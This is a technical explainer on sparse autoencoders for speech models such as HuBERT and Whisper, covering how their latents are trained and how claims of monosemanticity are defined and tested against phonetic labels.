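# Monosemanticity of sparse autoencoder latents in speech models, and how it is tested

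## Speech models, their frames and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers train SAEs because the internal state of a large network is hard to read directly. They hope that each entry in the list, called a latent, will stand for one thing that a person can name, and they call a latent that does so monosemantic. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, whose input already comes in words or pieces of words, whereas speech is continuous sound with no ready-made units. Informal attempts on a speech recogniser date from 2023, and systematic studies of speech models from 2025 and 2026.

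### From a waveform to a sequence of vectors

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, commonly taken 16,000 times a second. A speech model shortens this list to far fewer time steps, called frames, and represents each frame by a vector of several hundred numbers. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) shortens the list with seven convolutional layers. Each layer slides a short filter along its input, in steps of 5 for the first layer and 2 for the other six. Successive frames therefore start $5 \times 2^6 = 320$ samples (20 ms) apart, which gives 50 frames a second. Each frame covers 400 samples (25 ms), so neighbouring frames already overlap slightly at this stage.

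A Transformer, which has 12 layers in HuBERT's base version, then processes the frames. In each layer, every frame can use information from every other frame. The vector at frame 70 still corresponds to the moment 1.4 seconds into the recording, but by the last layer it may hold information about the whole utterance. A layer's output vector for one frame is called an activation, and in HuBERT base it has 768 numbers. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most SAEs work on it.

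HuBERT learns without any text. Hsu and colleagues first sorted the frames of 960 hours of audiobooks into 100 clusters, using 39 simple spectral measurements per frame. They then hid stretches of ten frames (200 ms) and trained the model to predict each hidden frame's cluster from the surrounding audio. For a second round, they made 500 new clusters from the first model's sixth-layer activations and trained again. Predicting these clusters well requires information about both how speech sounds and which sounds tend to follow others. WavLM, another model common in this literature, also learns from masked audio.

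OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet and the transcripts that came with them. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes this approach as weak supervision, in which the scale of the data makes up for noisy transcripts. Whisper's encoder turns audio into vectors, and its decoder writes text from them. The model takes 30 seconds of audio at a time and the encoder produces 1,500 vectors, so a frame also covers 20 ms here.

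CosyVoice3 generates speech from text. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer that reduces recorded speech to 25 discrete symbols a second. It projects an encoder's vector down to a few dimensions, rounds each to a whole number between $-K$ and $K$, and reads the rounded values as the digits of one number in base $2K+1$, which is the token. The tokenizer was trained on about 530,000 hours of audio for several tasks, including transcription and the recognition of emotions and sound events. A language model then reads the text and predicts speech tokens one at a time, and further networks turn the tokens into a waveform. The input to an SAE on that language model comes from text positions first, then from speech positions of 40 ms each. Qwen3-TTS, the main subject of *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan,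 Harwath and Choi, 2026), uses longer steps, at 12 a second. Each lasts more than 80 ms, which is long enough to span more than one short speech sound.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look inside such a model is to listen to the clips that most activate a single neuron (one coordinate of an activation). Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, did this with Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model at 39 million parameters. Reid used 10,000 two-second clips to examine the first 50 neurons in one of the encoder's MLP blocks, the part of a Transformer layer that processes each frame on its own. Reid labelled 40 of them, mostly as speech sounds such as "m" or "p", with two as noise and one as a microphone switching on, and left the other ten blank. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, Reid added that he had found nothing recognisable by ear in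 the first two of the encoder's four layers.

The labels fit less well when Reid listened to clips that activated a neuron only moderately. One neuron that had seemed to detect a single sound responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and another responded to both "c" and "g". Reid called these neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts.

Sadov repeated the exercise in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a late 2024 write-up from the Mozilla Builders programme, and partly disagreed with Reid. The strongest activations matched Reid's labels. But Sadov pointed out that "sh", "ch" and "j" sound alike, so a neuron might well stand for "j" and respond more weakly to sounds that resemble it less. Sadov was more troubled by the negative values. The neuron whose highest values fell on "m" also had its lowest values on "m", although one would expect low values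 to mean the sound was absent. These lowest values are small in magnitude because the neuron's output function has a floor near −0.17. Each study relies on one person's listening, with no labelled data and no score. Together they are decent evidence that the strongest examples make a neuron look more selective than it is. Whether a neuron for "sh", "ch" and "j" has three meanings or one depends on how finely the listener divides up sounds, and the same problem arises with every latent.

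The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, as directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in the plane the neurons span. The first neuron's activation is 1 when only A is on, at strength 1, and −0.5 when only B or only C is. Because the neuron responds to all three features, its activation alone gives little information about which are on. A later layer can still separate them by projecting the activations of both neurons onto each direction and ignoring negative results. But when A and B are on together, the projections onto their directions are each 0.5 instead of 1, so representing extra features this way helps only if few of them are on at once. This seems a fair assumption for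 phonemes or laughter, but less so for pitch, which has some value in every voiced frame.

Sadov explains that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Nothing in the architecture therefore gives its individual coordinates particular meanings. If the residual stream contains features, researchers have to find the directions they lie along. Inside an MLP block, the architecture does favour individual neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

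### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for those directions by learning to rebuild activations from a few parts. Write $h$ for the activation of one frame, with $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a code $z$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually several times $d$, and the decoder turns the code back into an estimate of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

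Each entry $z_j$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern it responds to, and its column $w_j$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation, $\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j w_j$. The non-linearity $\sigma$ sets some or most latents to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$.

An SAE trained only for reconstruction need not learn readable latents. Suppose $d = 768$, $m = 6{,}144$ and $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network can give each input number two latents, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and rebuild every activation perfectly with 1,536 latents that are as unreadable as the neurons. This copy keeps roughly 768 latents active in every frame, so a lower limit on the number of active latents rules it out. SAEs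 impose such a limit in several ways.

The older way adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes (the L1 norm):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

For a single latent whose direction has length 1 and whose ideal value is $a > 0$, the SAE now minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Weak latents go to zero, as intended, but the remaining latents are all too small by $\lambda/2$.

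TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the frame vectors of a speech codec as $z_t = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e_t - b_{\text{pre}}), k)$, where $e_t$ is the vector at frame $t$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Sadov tried both methods on Whisper and found that L1 tended to reconstruct better, while TopK trained more stably. On one set of background noises, every L1 run failed numerically.

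TopK keeps the same number of latents, $k$, active in every frame, though a frame of silence surely needs fewer than a frame of laughter over music. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ activations, so the number of active latents can vary between activations but averages $k$. After training, the method replaces this selection with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest entries kept in training batches. The threshold matters for later tests because, if a study instead pools over one recording at a time, whether a latent counts as active in a given frame depends on the other frames of that recording.

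### Explained variance and dead latents

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the activations' spread around their mean $\bar h$ that the SAE recovers:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 50$ on CosyVoice3's language model. Explained variance was 0.97 to 0.99 in the early layers and fell to 0.82 at layer 20, where it was 0.08 lower at speech positions than at text positions. They drew their most detailed examples from layer 20, where the latents leave nearly a fifth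 of the variance unexplained. High explained variance doesn't make the latents meaningful, as the copying solution shows.

A latent is dead if it never activates on any data. Sadov, citing work by Gao and colleagues on language models, reports that up to 90% of latents in large SAEs can be dead without countermeasures. The common countermeasure, which Koriagin and colleagues used, is an extra loss term that pushes dead latents back into use. Sadov's TopK dictionary for Whisper tiny still had many dead latents despite this term. Diwan and colleagues chose their dictionary sizes partly by the share of inactive latents. On Qwen3-TTS they ended up with as many latents as input dimensions at layer 3 and twelve times as many at layer 26. The nominal size of a dictionary can therefore be a poor guide to how many latents there are to interpret, and a percentage "of all latents" may or may not include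 the dead ones.

The informal studies also trained SAEs on Whisper tiny's residual stream. Reid found latents for "r", "n" and "p". Sadov's L1 dictionary had only 200 latents, and many of them responded to groups of similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". One responded to word boundaries, even where there was no silence. A much larger TopK dictionary still had a latent that responded to both "p" and "b".

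### One dictionary in numbers

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) describe the most fully documented set-up in *AudioSAE*. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, and analysed HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, which both have 768 numbers per activation. They tried dictionaries 8 and 32 times as wide as the activation, and values of $k$ from 25 to 200. The two widths differed little in reconstruction, and they chose the narrower one with $k = 50$.

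Each 20 ms frame enters the SAE as 768 numbers. The encoder computes $8 \times 768 = 6{,}144$ latents, of which about 50, or 0.8%, stay above zero, and the decoder rebuilds the 768 numbers by adding up about 50 directions. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) states that exactly 50 latents are active per frame in these same SAEs, but BatchTopK fixes only the average. One second of audio gives 50 frames, so about 2,500 of 307,200 latent values are active. If all latents were active equally often, each would be active in about one frame out of 123, or once every two and a half seconds.

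Training ran for 200,000 steps of 2,500 activations each, for a total of 500 million frames, or just under 2,800 hours at 50 frames a second. On average, 40% of a batch came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from noises and other sounds, so one should expect many latents to respond to music and noise. The training code drew activations at random from a large buffer, so the SAE had no information about which frames were adjacent. If a latent stays active through a whole vowel, this is because the speech model's activations stay similar from frame to frame.

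The SAE's reconstructions keep most of the information Whisper uses to transcribe speech. When Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues replaced the original activations at the encoder's last layer with these reconstructions, the word error rate on clean read speech rose from 5.1% to 5.2%.

### Forced alignment and probes

To check whether a latent responds to a phoneme, a researcher has to know which phoneme each frame contains. Labeling millions of frames by hand is impractical, but forced alignment can label them automatically if the text of the recording is known. The aligner looks up the words in a pronouncing dictionary to get the sequence of phonemes, then uses an acoustic model to find the start and end times that best fit the recording, keeping the phonemes in order. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues used a standard tool, the Montreal Forced Aligner, on 1,000 recordings of read speech. Hsu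 and colleagues call labels of this kind "pseudo-phonetic". They are a model's estimates, and they are least certain where one sound passes into the next.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts a label from activations or latents. If it succeeds on recordings it hasn't seen, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the speech model uses the information, or that any single latent carries it, since a probe with thousands of inputs can combine weak evidence from many of them. Diwan and colleagues therefore also ran sparse probes. They ranked the latents by how much each one's average value differs between examples with and without the label, then gave the classifier only the top one, two, five or ten. Many of their labels, such as accent or emotion, apply to a whole utterance. For these they used each latent's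 highest value in the utterance, which discards information about when the latent was active.

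## What it means for a latent to be monosemantic

### Where the word comes from

"Monosemantic" is the opposite of an older term, "polysemantic", which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied to a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it has a single meaning, some visual property shared by all three, because an image optimised from scratch to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

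*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons and showed that it can arise during training if each feature is rarely present. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and claimed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the latents were "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". This comparison treats monosemanticity as a matter of degree.

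Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models trained to have no superposition. They explain this with the example of a neuron that is either on or off and helps predict which of four equally likely things comes next. If the neuron is on for only one of the four, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Polysemanticity describes how a neuron behaves, and superposition is only one possible cause.

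Bricken and colleagues spelled out what they wanted to establish about a few latents, chosen because they were easy to test. One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (pieces of text) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent misses some Arabic. In a handful of random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" five times, and each time another Arabic latent was active. Bricken and colleagues also checked that the latent affected the model's predictions in the expected way, that no single neuron was equivalent to it, and that a similar latent appeared in a second model.

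Speech papers use "monosemantic" more loosely. Aparin and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on text and images, for the claim that SAEs extract monosemantic features. *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026), which studies a language model that accepts audio, defines a monosemantic feature as one that "consistently captures a single characteristic". "Consistently" suggests that the latent doesn't miss the characteristic, and "single" that it responds to nothing else. *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) reports "partial rather than complete monosemanticity" in HuBERT, because some latents favoured one class of sounds while others were active on all classes.

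### Five claims

When someone calls a latent monosemantic for a concept, they may be claiming any of the following:

1. The latent is active only when the concept is present (precision).
2. The latent is active whenever the concept is present (recall).
3. The latent's value rises and falls with the degree of the concept.
4. Changing the latent changes that concept in the model's output and nothing else.
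5. The latent corresponds to a unit that the speech model itself uses.

Precision and recall have simple formulas. If $A$ is the set of frames on which the latent is active and $C$ the set of frames that carry the concept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Latents often have high precision but incomplete recall. Aparin and colleagues compared latents with the brain activity of people listening to audiobooks. Many of the latents that correlated with brain activity were active mostly on particular vowels, but not on every instance of them. Other latents may cover the missing instances, as with the Arabic prefix, but a researcher who takes an inactive latent to mean that the vowel is absent will sometimes be wrong.

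A latent can easily have high recall but low precision. Suppose that the sound [b] (phoneticians write speech sounds, or phones, in square brackets) takes up 2% of frames, and that the vocal folds vibrate in half of all frames, including every [b] frame. A latent that is active on every frame with vibration then has a recall of 1 for [b] but a precision of only 0.04. A latent that is always active has a recall of 1 for every concept. Precision, in turn, should be compared with how often the concept occurs. A precision of 81% is impressive for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the data, but it would be unremarkable for "speech" in a collection of audiobooks.

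How well a latent's value tracks the degree of a property is independent of its precision and recall. A latent that is active in every voiced frame and rises steadily with pitch would track pitch perfectly, but it would have poor precision as a detector of high-pitched voices because it is also active on low ones. A latent with the value 3 on every nasal sound and 0 elsewhere has perfect precision and recall but doesn't indicate how nasal each sound is. A value can also rise without reflecting degree. For the Arabic latent, precision climbs from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% at values above 5. Being in Arabic script is hardly a matter of degree, so the value probably reflects how strong the evidence for Arabic is.

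The claim about output concerns the latent's decoder direction, while precision and recall depend on its encoder. Training fits both but doesn't guarantee that they represent the same concept. For example, a latent's decoder direction could make consonants more voiced while its encoder threshold is so low that the latent is also active during silence. Increasing the latent's activation would then change only voicing, despite its poor precision. Conversely, a latent could be active on all laughter and nothing else, yet setting it to zero might change nothing because other latents carry the same information.

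A latent that meets all these criteria might still not be a unit of the speech model. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could reflect structure in the data that the model never uses. For example, a latent could detect the hum of one microphone perfectly even though no later layer uses that direction. Forcing the latent to a very high value might still change the output, by pushing the activation outside its normal range.

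A model can also use units that researchers would not think to look for. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A similarly unexpected speech latent would score poorly on precision and recall against any list of concepts researchers wrote in advance.

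### Disentanglement and completeness

Precision and recall compare one latent with one concept. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed measures that cover many latents and concepts together. To compute them, we train a predictor for each concept that takes all $m$ latents as input. Let $R_{jc}$ be the importance of latent $j$ for predicting concept $c$, for example the absolute size of its weight in a linear regression. The values $R_{jc}$ form a table with one row per latent and one column per concept.

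Disentanglement looks along a row. Each latent's importances, divided by their sum, become shares $p_{jc}$, and their entropy measures how widely the latent is spread over the $K$ concepts:

$$p_{jc} = \frac{R_{jc}}{\sum_{c'} R_{jc'}}, \qquad D_j = 1 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_{jc} \log_K p_{jc}$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the latent matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average of the $D_j$, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance, so latents that predict nothing barely affect it.

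Completeness looks down a column, to see how many latents one concept needs:

$$q_{jc} = \frac{R_{jc}}{\sum_{j'} R_{j'c}}, \qquad C_c = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_{jc} \log_m q_{jc}$$

$C_c$ is 1 if a single latent does all the work for concept $c$, and 0 if all $m$ latents contribute equally.

Monosemanticity means that each latent should serve one concept. Completeness is the converse, that each concept should need few latents, and a code can have one without the other. Suppose there are four phones, [p], [b], [t] and [d], and eight latents. If each phone has two latents of its own, equally important, every latent serves one concept and disentanglement is 1, but completeness is only $1 - \log_8 2 = 0.67$. Suppose instead that one latent serves [p] and [b] equally, another serves [t] and [d] equally, and the other six do nothing. Each phone then needs only one latent, so completeness is 1, but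 disentanglement falls to $1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$. This code would probably also be bad at telling [p] from [b], but neither score measures that, because both use only shares of importance. Eastwood and Williams therefore have a third measure, informativeness, for how accurately the latents predict each concept.

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) found higher completeness in SAE codes than in the original activations and describes this as better disentanglement. Higher completeness means that acoustic properties are concentrated in fewer latents, but each of those latents might still serve several properties. In a large dictionary, the score also falls slowly as a property spreads over more latents. With the study's 2,048 latents, a property spread evenly over ten latents scores 0.70, and one spread evenly over a hundred scores 0.40.

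Disentanglement also has a weakness, because it lowers a latent's score when concepts overlap. All nasal sounds are sonorants (sounds made with freely flowing air), and nearly all sonorants are voiced. A latent that responds only to nasals may therefore help to predict "nasal", "sonorant" and "voiced". If all three are on the list of concepts, the latent can score well below 1. A shorter list would raise its score without any change in its behaviour.

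### The verdict depends on the list of concepts

The same problem affects precision and recall. Voiced stops are the sounds [b], [d] and [g], in which the speaker blocks the airflow and releases it while the vocal folds vibrate or nearly vibrate. Suppose a latent is active on every frame of these three sounds and on nothing else, and each sound makes up a third of the frames. Aparin and colleagues label a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme makes up more than half of its active frames. This latent would get no phoneme label, but it would have a precision and recall of 1 for "voiced stop" if the labels were phonological classes, which group sounds by how speakers make them.

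The label also depends on the choice of recordings. If [d] were so common in them that it filled 55% of the latent's active frames, the same rule would label the latent a [d] latent. A coarse list of labels can also hide the fact that a latent responds to different sounds, since a latent active only on [p] and [g] has perfect precision for "stop".

Parra trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the last layer of the large version of HuBERT and averaged the activations of the most variable latents over the frames of each phonological class. Some had higher averages for affricates such as "ch". Three others, numbers 170, 1627 and 3320, were active across all the classes. Parra describes this as polysemanticity, but he also calls such latents "high-order", meaning that they detect several categories. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these descriptions, because a latent that is active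 across every class might respond to several unrelated things or might follow a single property that isn't on the list, such as loudness or the speaker's voice. Averages also combine how often a latent is active with how strongly, so a high average for affricates doesn't establish good recall.

Free-text labels aren't limited to a fixed list, but they are less exact. Faisal and colleagues give "rising pitch" as an example of a characteristic and "high tone" as an example of a human-readable label. Pitch can rise in a low voice and fall in a high one, so a latent for rising pitch would fail a careful test for high tone, and vice versa.

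### What counts as one concept

If concepts can be added to the list, almost any latent that fails the test can be made to pass. For example, a latent that is active on [p], [g] and laughter has perfect precision and recall once the concept "[p], [g] or laughter" is added. More data on when the latent is active won't help, because the invented concept fits the activity exactly. Philosophers of mind call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem.

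The usual definitions rely on a word or short phrase to exclude such concepts. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to "unrelated" inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) refers to "semantically distinct" contexts. Both definitions need an independent standard for which inputs are related. Olah and colleagues had one for the cat and car neuron, because the optimised image contained separate cat parts and car parts.

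Phonology provides a standard for judging whether a latent that responds to speech sounds is monosemantic. Phonologists describe each sound by features such as voicing, lip rounding and nasality, and they call a group of sounds a natural class if a short combination of feature values fits every sound in the group and no others. Voiced stops are a natural class, but [p] and [g] are not, because [b] and [k] share every feature value that [p] and [g] have in common. By this standard, a latent that responded to [p] and [g] but not to [b] or [k] would be polysemantic, even if someone had a convenient name for what it responded to.

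This standard does not cover laughter, emotion or background noise. Linguists also designed it to describe languages, and a speech model might group sounds differently. Evidence that speech models use the same features would strengthen the case for using it.

### Evidence from phonological vector arithmetic

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this on HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, which also learns from audio alone. [b] differs from [p] in voicing, and [d] differs from [t] in the same way. If a model represents voicing as one direction that these sounds share, then adding the difference between [d] and [t] to [p] should give roughly [b]:

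$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[p]} + r_{[d]} - r_{[t]}$$

Here $r$ is the average activation over the frames of one spoken phone. Choi and colleagues used PanPhon, a library that gives 21 phonological features for each sound, to collect all sets of four phones whose feature differences match in this way. They found 236 sets in English recordings with hand-marked phone boundaries and 468 in recordings of 95 other languages. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. A set counted as a success if the right-hand side was more similar to [b] than a random other phone was, but less similar than another instance of [b], and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

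On English, 94% of the sets succeeded in HuBERT's last layer and 92% in WavLM's. The success rate was 61% in wav2vec 2.0's middle layers, and 19% and 0% for two standard descriptions of the sound spectrum. On the other languages, WavLM's rate was still 93%, although it was trained only on English and 68% of the sets contained a phone absent from the English data. HuBERT's rate fell to 45%.

These rates probably overstate how well the arithmetic works. The test checks whether the combination is closer to [b] than to a random other phone, which will often be a vowel, while [p] and [d] already resemble [b] before any arithmetic. A harder test would be whether the combination is closer to [b] than [p] or [d] is alone. The rate also depends on processing, since the spectral description that scored 19% rose to 67% when Choi and colleagues cut out each phone before analysing it. A separate, more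 reassuring test measures whether [b] minus [p] points the same way as [d] minus [t] more than mismatched pairs do. The speech models again did better than the spectral descriptions, although their best layers were now mostly in the middle of the network.

Choi and colleagues also changed activations directly. For each feature, they subtracted the average activation of phones without it from the average of phones with it. They added this vector, multiplied by a number between −5 and 5, to the frames of one phone in WavLM's last layer, and trained a separate network to turn the result back into sound. For all eight features they tried, the acoustic measurement moved gradually in the expected direction. For example, adding the rounding vector to the vowel [i] lowered its resonant frequencies, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no rounded version of [i].

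There is decent evidence that HuBERT and WavLM represent properties that many phones share, so it would be a mistake to call a latent for voiced stops polysemantic because it covers three phonemes. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds practical support. Its method describes each WavLM frame by its position along vectors for these properties and finds phone boundaries where the description changes, with some help from the sound spectrum. After fitting on English, the method averaged 72.0 on a standard boundary score across other kinds of speech, against 69.2 for the best fully retrained model. On the English test set, the retrained model scored higher, 89.6 to 80.0. The method could also identify phones absent from the training data by matching the description to PanPhon's feature values.

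However, the vectors for nasal, sonorant and voiced point partly the same way, with cosines above 0.5, so adding one also moves the activation along the others. The difference between a single pair of phones has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the vector computed from all phones, probably because most pairs differ in more than one feature. Adding the strident vector to [b], which should make it hiss, also removed the burst of air at its release. Choi and colleagues see this as a coherent change, since hissing sounds such as [s] have no burst. But "ch" is strident and does have one, so the vector seems to represent more than stridency. Choi and colleagues also caution that because they tested only one feature system, they can't tell a true phonological feature from a consistent phonetic difference.

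Choi and colleagues computed these vectors from labels, and an SAE trained on the same activations might not find them. Suppose a model represents [b] as the sum of a voicing direction, a lip direction and a stop direction. An SAE can reconstruct [b] with three latents, or with one latent whose decoder direction is the sum of the three. The single latent counts only once towards the limit on active latents, so training should favour it if the dictionary has room, and a dictionary of several thousand latents has room for a few dozen phonemes. The single latent would have perfect precision and recall for [b] but wouldn't correspond to any single unit of the speech model.

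## Testing latents against phonetic, speaker and sound labels

Precision and recall are the easiest parts of the monosemanticity claim to test, because they only require counting frames in labelled recordings. The result still depends on the criterion for calling a latent active, how common each label is, and what counts would be expected by chance.

### Counting frames

Forced alignment gives a start and end time for every phoneme, which researchers convert into one label per frame. In HuBERT, frame $t$ is centred at $20t + 12.5$ ms. If the aligner places the phoneme /s/ between 1,400 and 1,490 ms, frames 70 to 73 carry the label /s/.

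In an invented example, 6.2% of 100,000 labelled frames are /s/ and 3% are /z/. A latent is active on 1,000 of the frames, of which 620 are /s/, 300 are /z/ and 80 are something else. In English, /s/ and /z/ are the alveolar fricatives, hissing sounds that speakers make with the tongue near the ridge behind the upper front teeth. They differ only in voicing.

| Label | Frames with the label | Of these, latent active | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ share of all frames |
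|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /s/ | 6,200 | 620 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 10 |
| /z/ | 3,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Alveolar fricative | 9,200 | 920 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Anything else | 90,800 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

A majority rule gives a latent the label of any phoneme that fills more than half of its active frames, so it would label this latent "/s/". But the latent is active on one in ten /s/ frames and one in ten /z/ frames, so whether it is active doesn't distinguish between the two sounds. It gets the label "/s/" only because /s/ is about twice as common as /z/. "Alveolar fricative" is a much better description, though the latent still misses 90% of alveolar fricative frames.

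The last column corrects for how common each label is. Statisticians call this ratio lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{|A \cap C| \,/\, |A|}{|C| \,/\, N}$$

Here $A$ is again the set of frames on which the latent is active, $C$ the set of frames that carry the label, and $N$ the total number of frames. A lift of 1 means that the latent is active no more often on frames with the label than on other frames. Lift can also be misleadingly large for rare labels. If the consonant in the middle of "vision" makes up 0.1% of frames, a latent with a precision of only 0.05 for it has a lift of 50, so it makes sense to report precision and recall alongside lift.

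All these numbers change with the activity threshold. Suppose that, when we count only values above 2, our latent is active on 200 frames and 180 of them are /s/. Its precision for /s/ is now 0.90 and its recall is 0.03. At this threshold, it does respond more to /s/ than to /z/. Either threshold is acceptable, but a precision figure means little unless we know which one the researcher used.

It's also possible to avoid thresholds. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs for language models with the underlying models through a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. For speech, let $P$ be the distribution of a latent's values on frames with the concept, $Q$ the distribution on all other frames, and $M$ the average of the two. The distance is then

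$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This distance ignores how common the concept is. A latent that is active on every /s/ and on a tenth of all other frames separates the two groups well, but in our example its precision for /s/ would be only 0.40.

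Whatever the measure, it helps to repeat the procedure with meaningless labels, for example by shifting the alignment ten seconds against the audio. The shifted labels have the same frequencies and durations as the real ones, so any latent that still seems selective must do so by chance. Chance matters most for latents that are rarely active. A latent that is active on only five frames, all from a single /s/, has a precision of 1 for /s/, but those frames amount to one observation.

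### Phoneme labels in HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin and colleagues used the majority rule to label latents in the last layers of HuBERT and Whisper. In a test set of 1,000 recordings, they then counted a frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label. By this standard, 92% of Whisper frames and 89% of HuBERT frames were correct.

This is weak evidence about single latents. About 50 latents are active in a frame, and one right label among them is enough, no matter how many wrong labels accompany it. Suppose there are 39 equally common phonemes and every latent has a random label. The chance that at least one of $n$ active latents has the right label is

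$$1 - \left(\tfrac{38}{39}\right)^n$$

which is 73% for 50 labelled latents and 23% for 10. Aparin and colleagues do not report how many of the active latents have a phoneme label, so we can't tell which of these is the fairer comparison. They report no results for random or shifted labels either. They mention an activity threshold for this test without giving its value. (In a different analysis, where they had a model describe the latents, they used 0.1.)

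Random labels are also an easy baseline to beat, since the majority rule ensures that each label fits more than half of the latent's active frames, at least in the recordings that supplied the labels. Latents that barely pass the rule would be a harder baseline. If three labelled latents are active in a frame, each is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is right with probability $1 - 0.45^3 \approx 0.91$. An accuracy of about 0.9 could therefore come from latents that are wrong nearly half the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because several latents will be wrong on the same ambiguous frame, so reaching that accuracy would take more than three latents, but up to 50 are available.

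The test provides some evidence of selectivity. No English phoneme comes close to filling half of all frames. A phoneme with 8% of the frames would need a lift above 6 before a latent could take its label, and rarer phonemes would need a much higher lift. So the labelled latents, if they are active often enough to rule out luck, respond to something phonetic. The test can't establish whether they respond to the phoneme itself or to a broader class, as with our invented latent. The distribution of precision and recall over individual latents would be far more informative, and Aparin and colleagues could compute it from the counts they already have.

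They also ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on single latents. Five speakers read out the letters of the English alphabet, and a classifier had to distinguish one vowel letter from the others. They added latents to the classifier one at a time, starting with those whose average values differed most between that letter and the others, relative to the spread within each group. One or two latents were enough for high accuracy, but so were one or two of HuBERT's own coordinates, so the result doesn't favour the SAE. The task is also easier than recognising phonemes in running speech, because the letters were spoken in isolation and the same five people supplied both the training and the test recordings.

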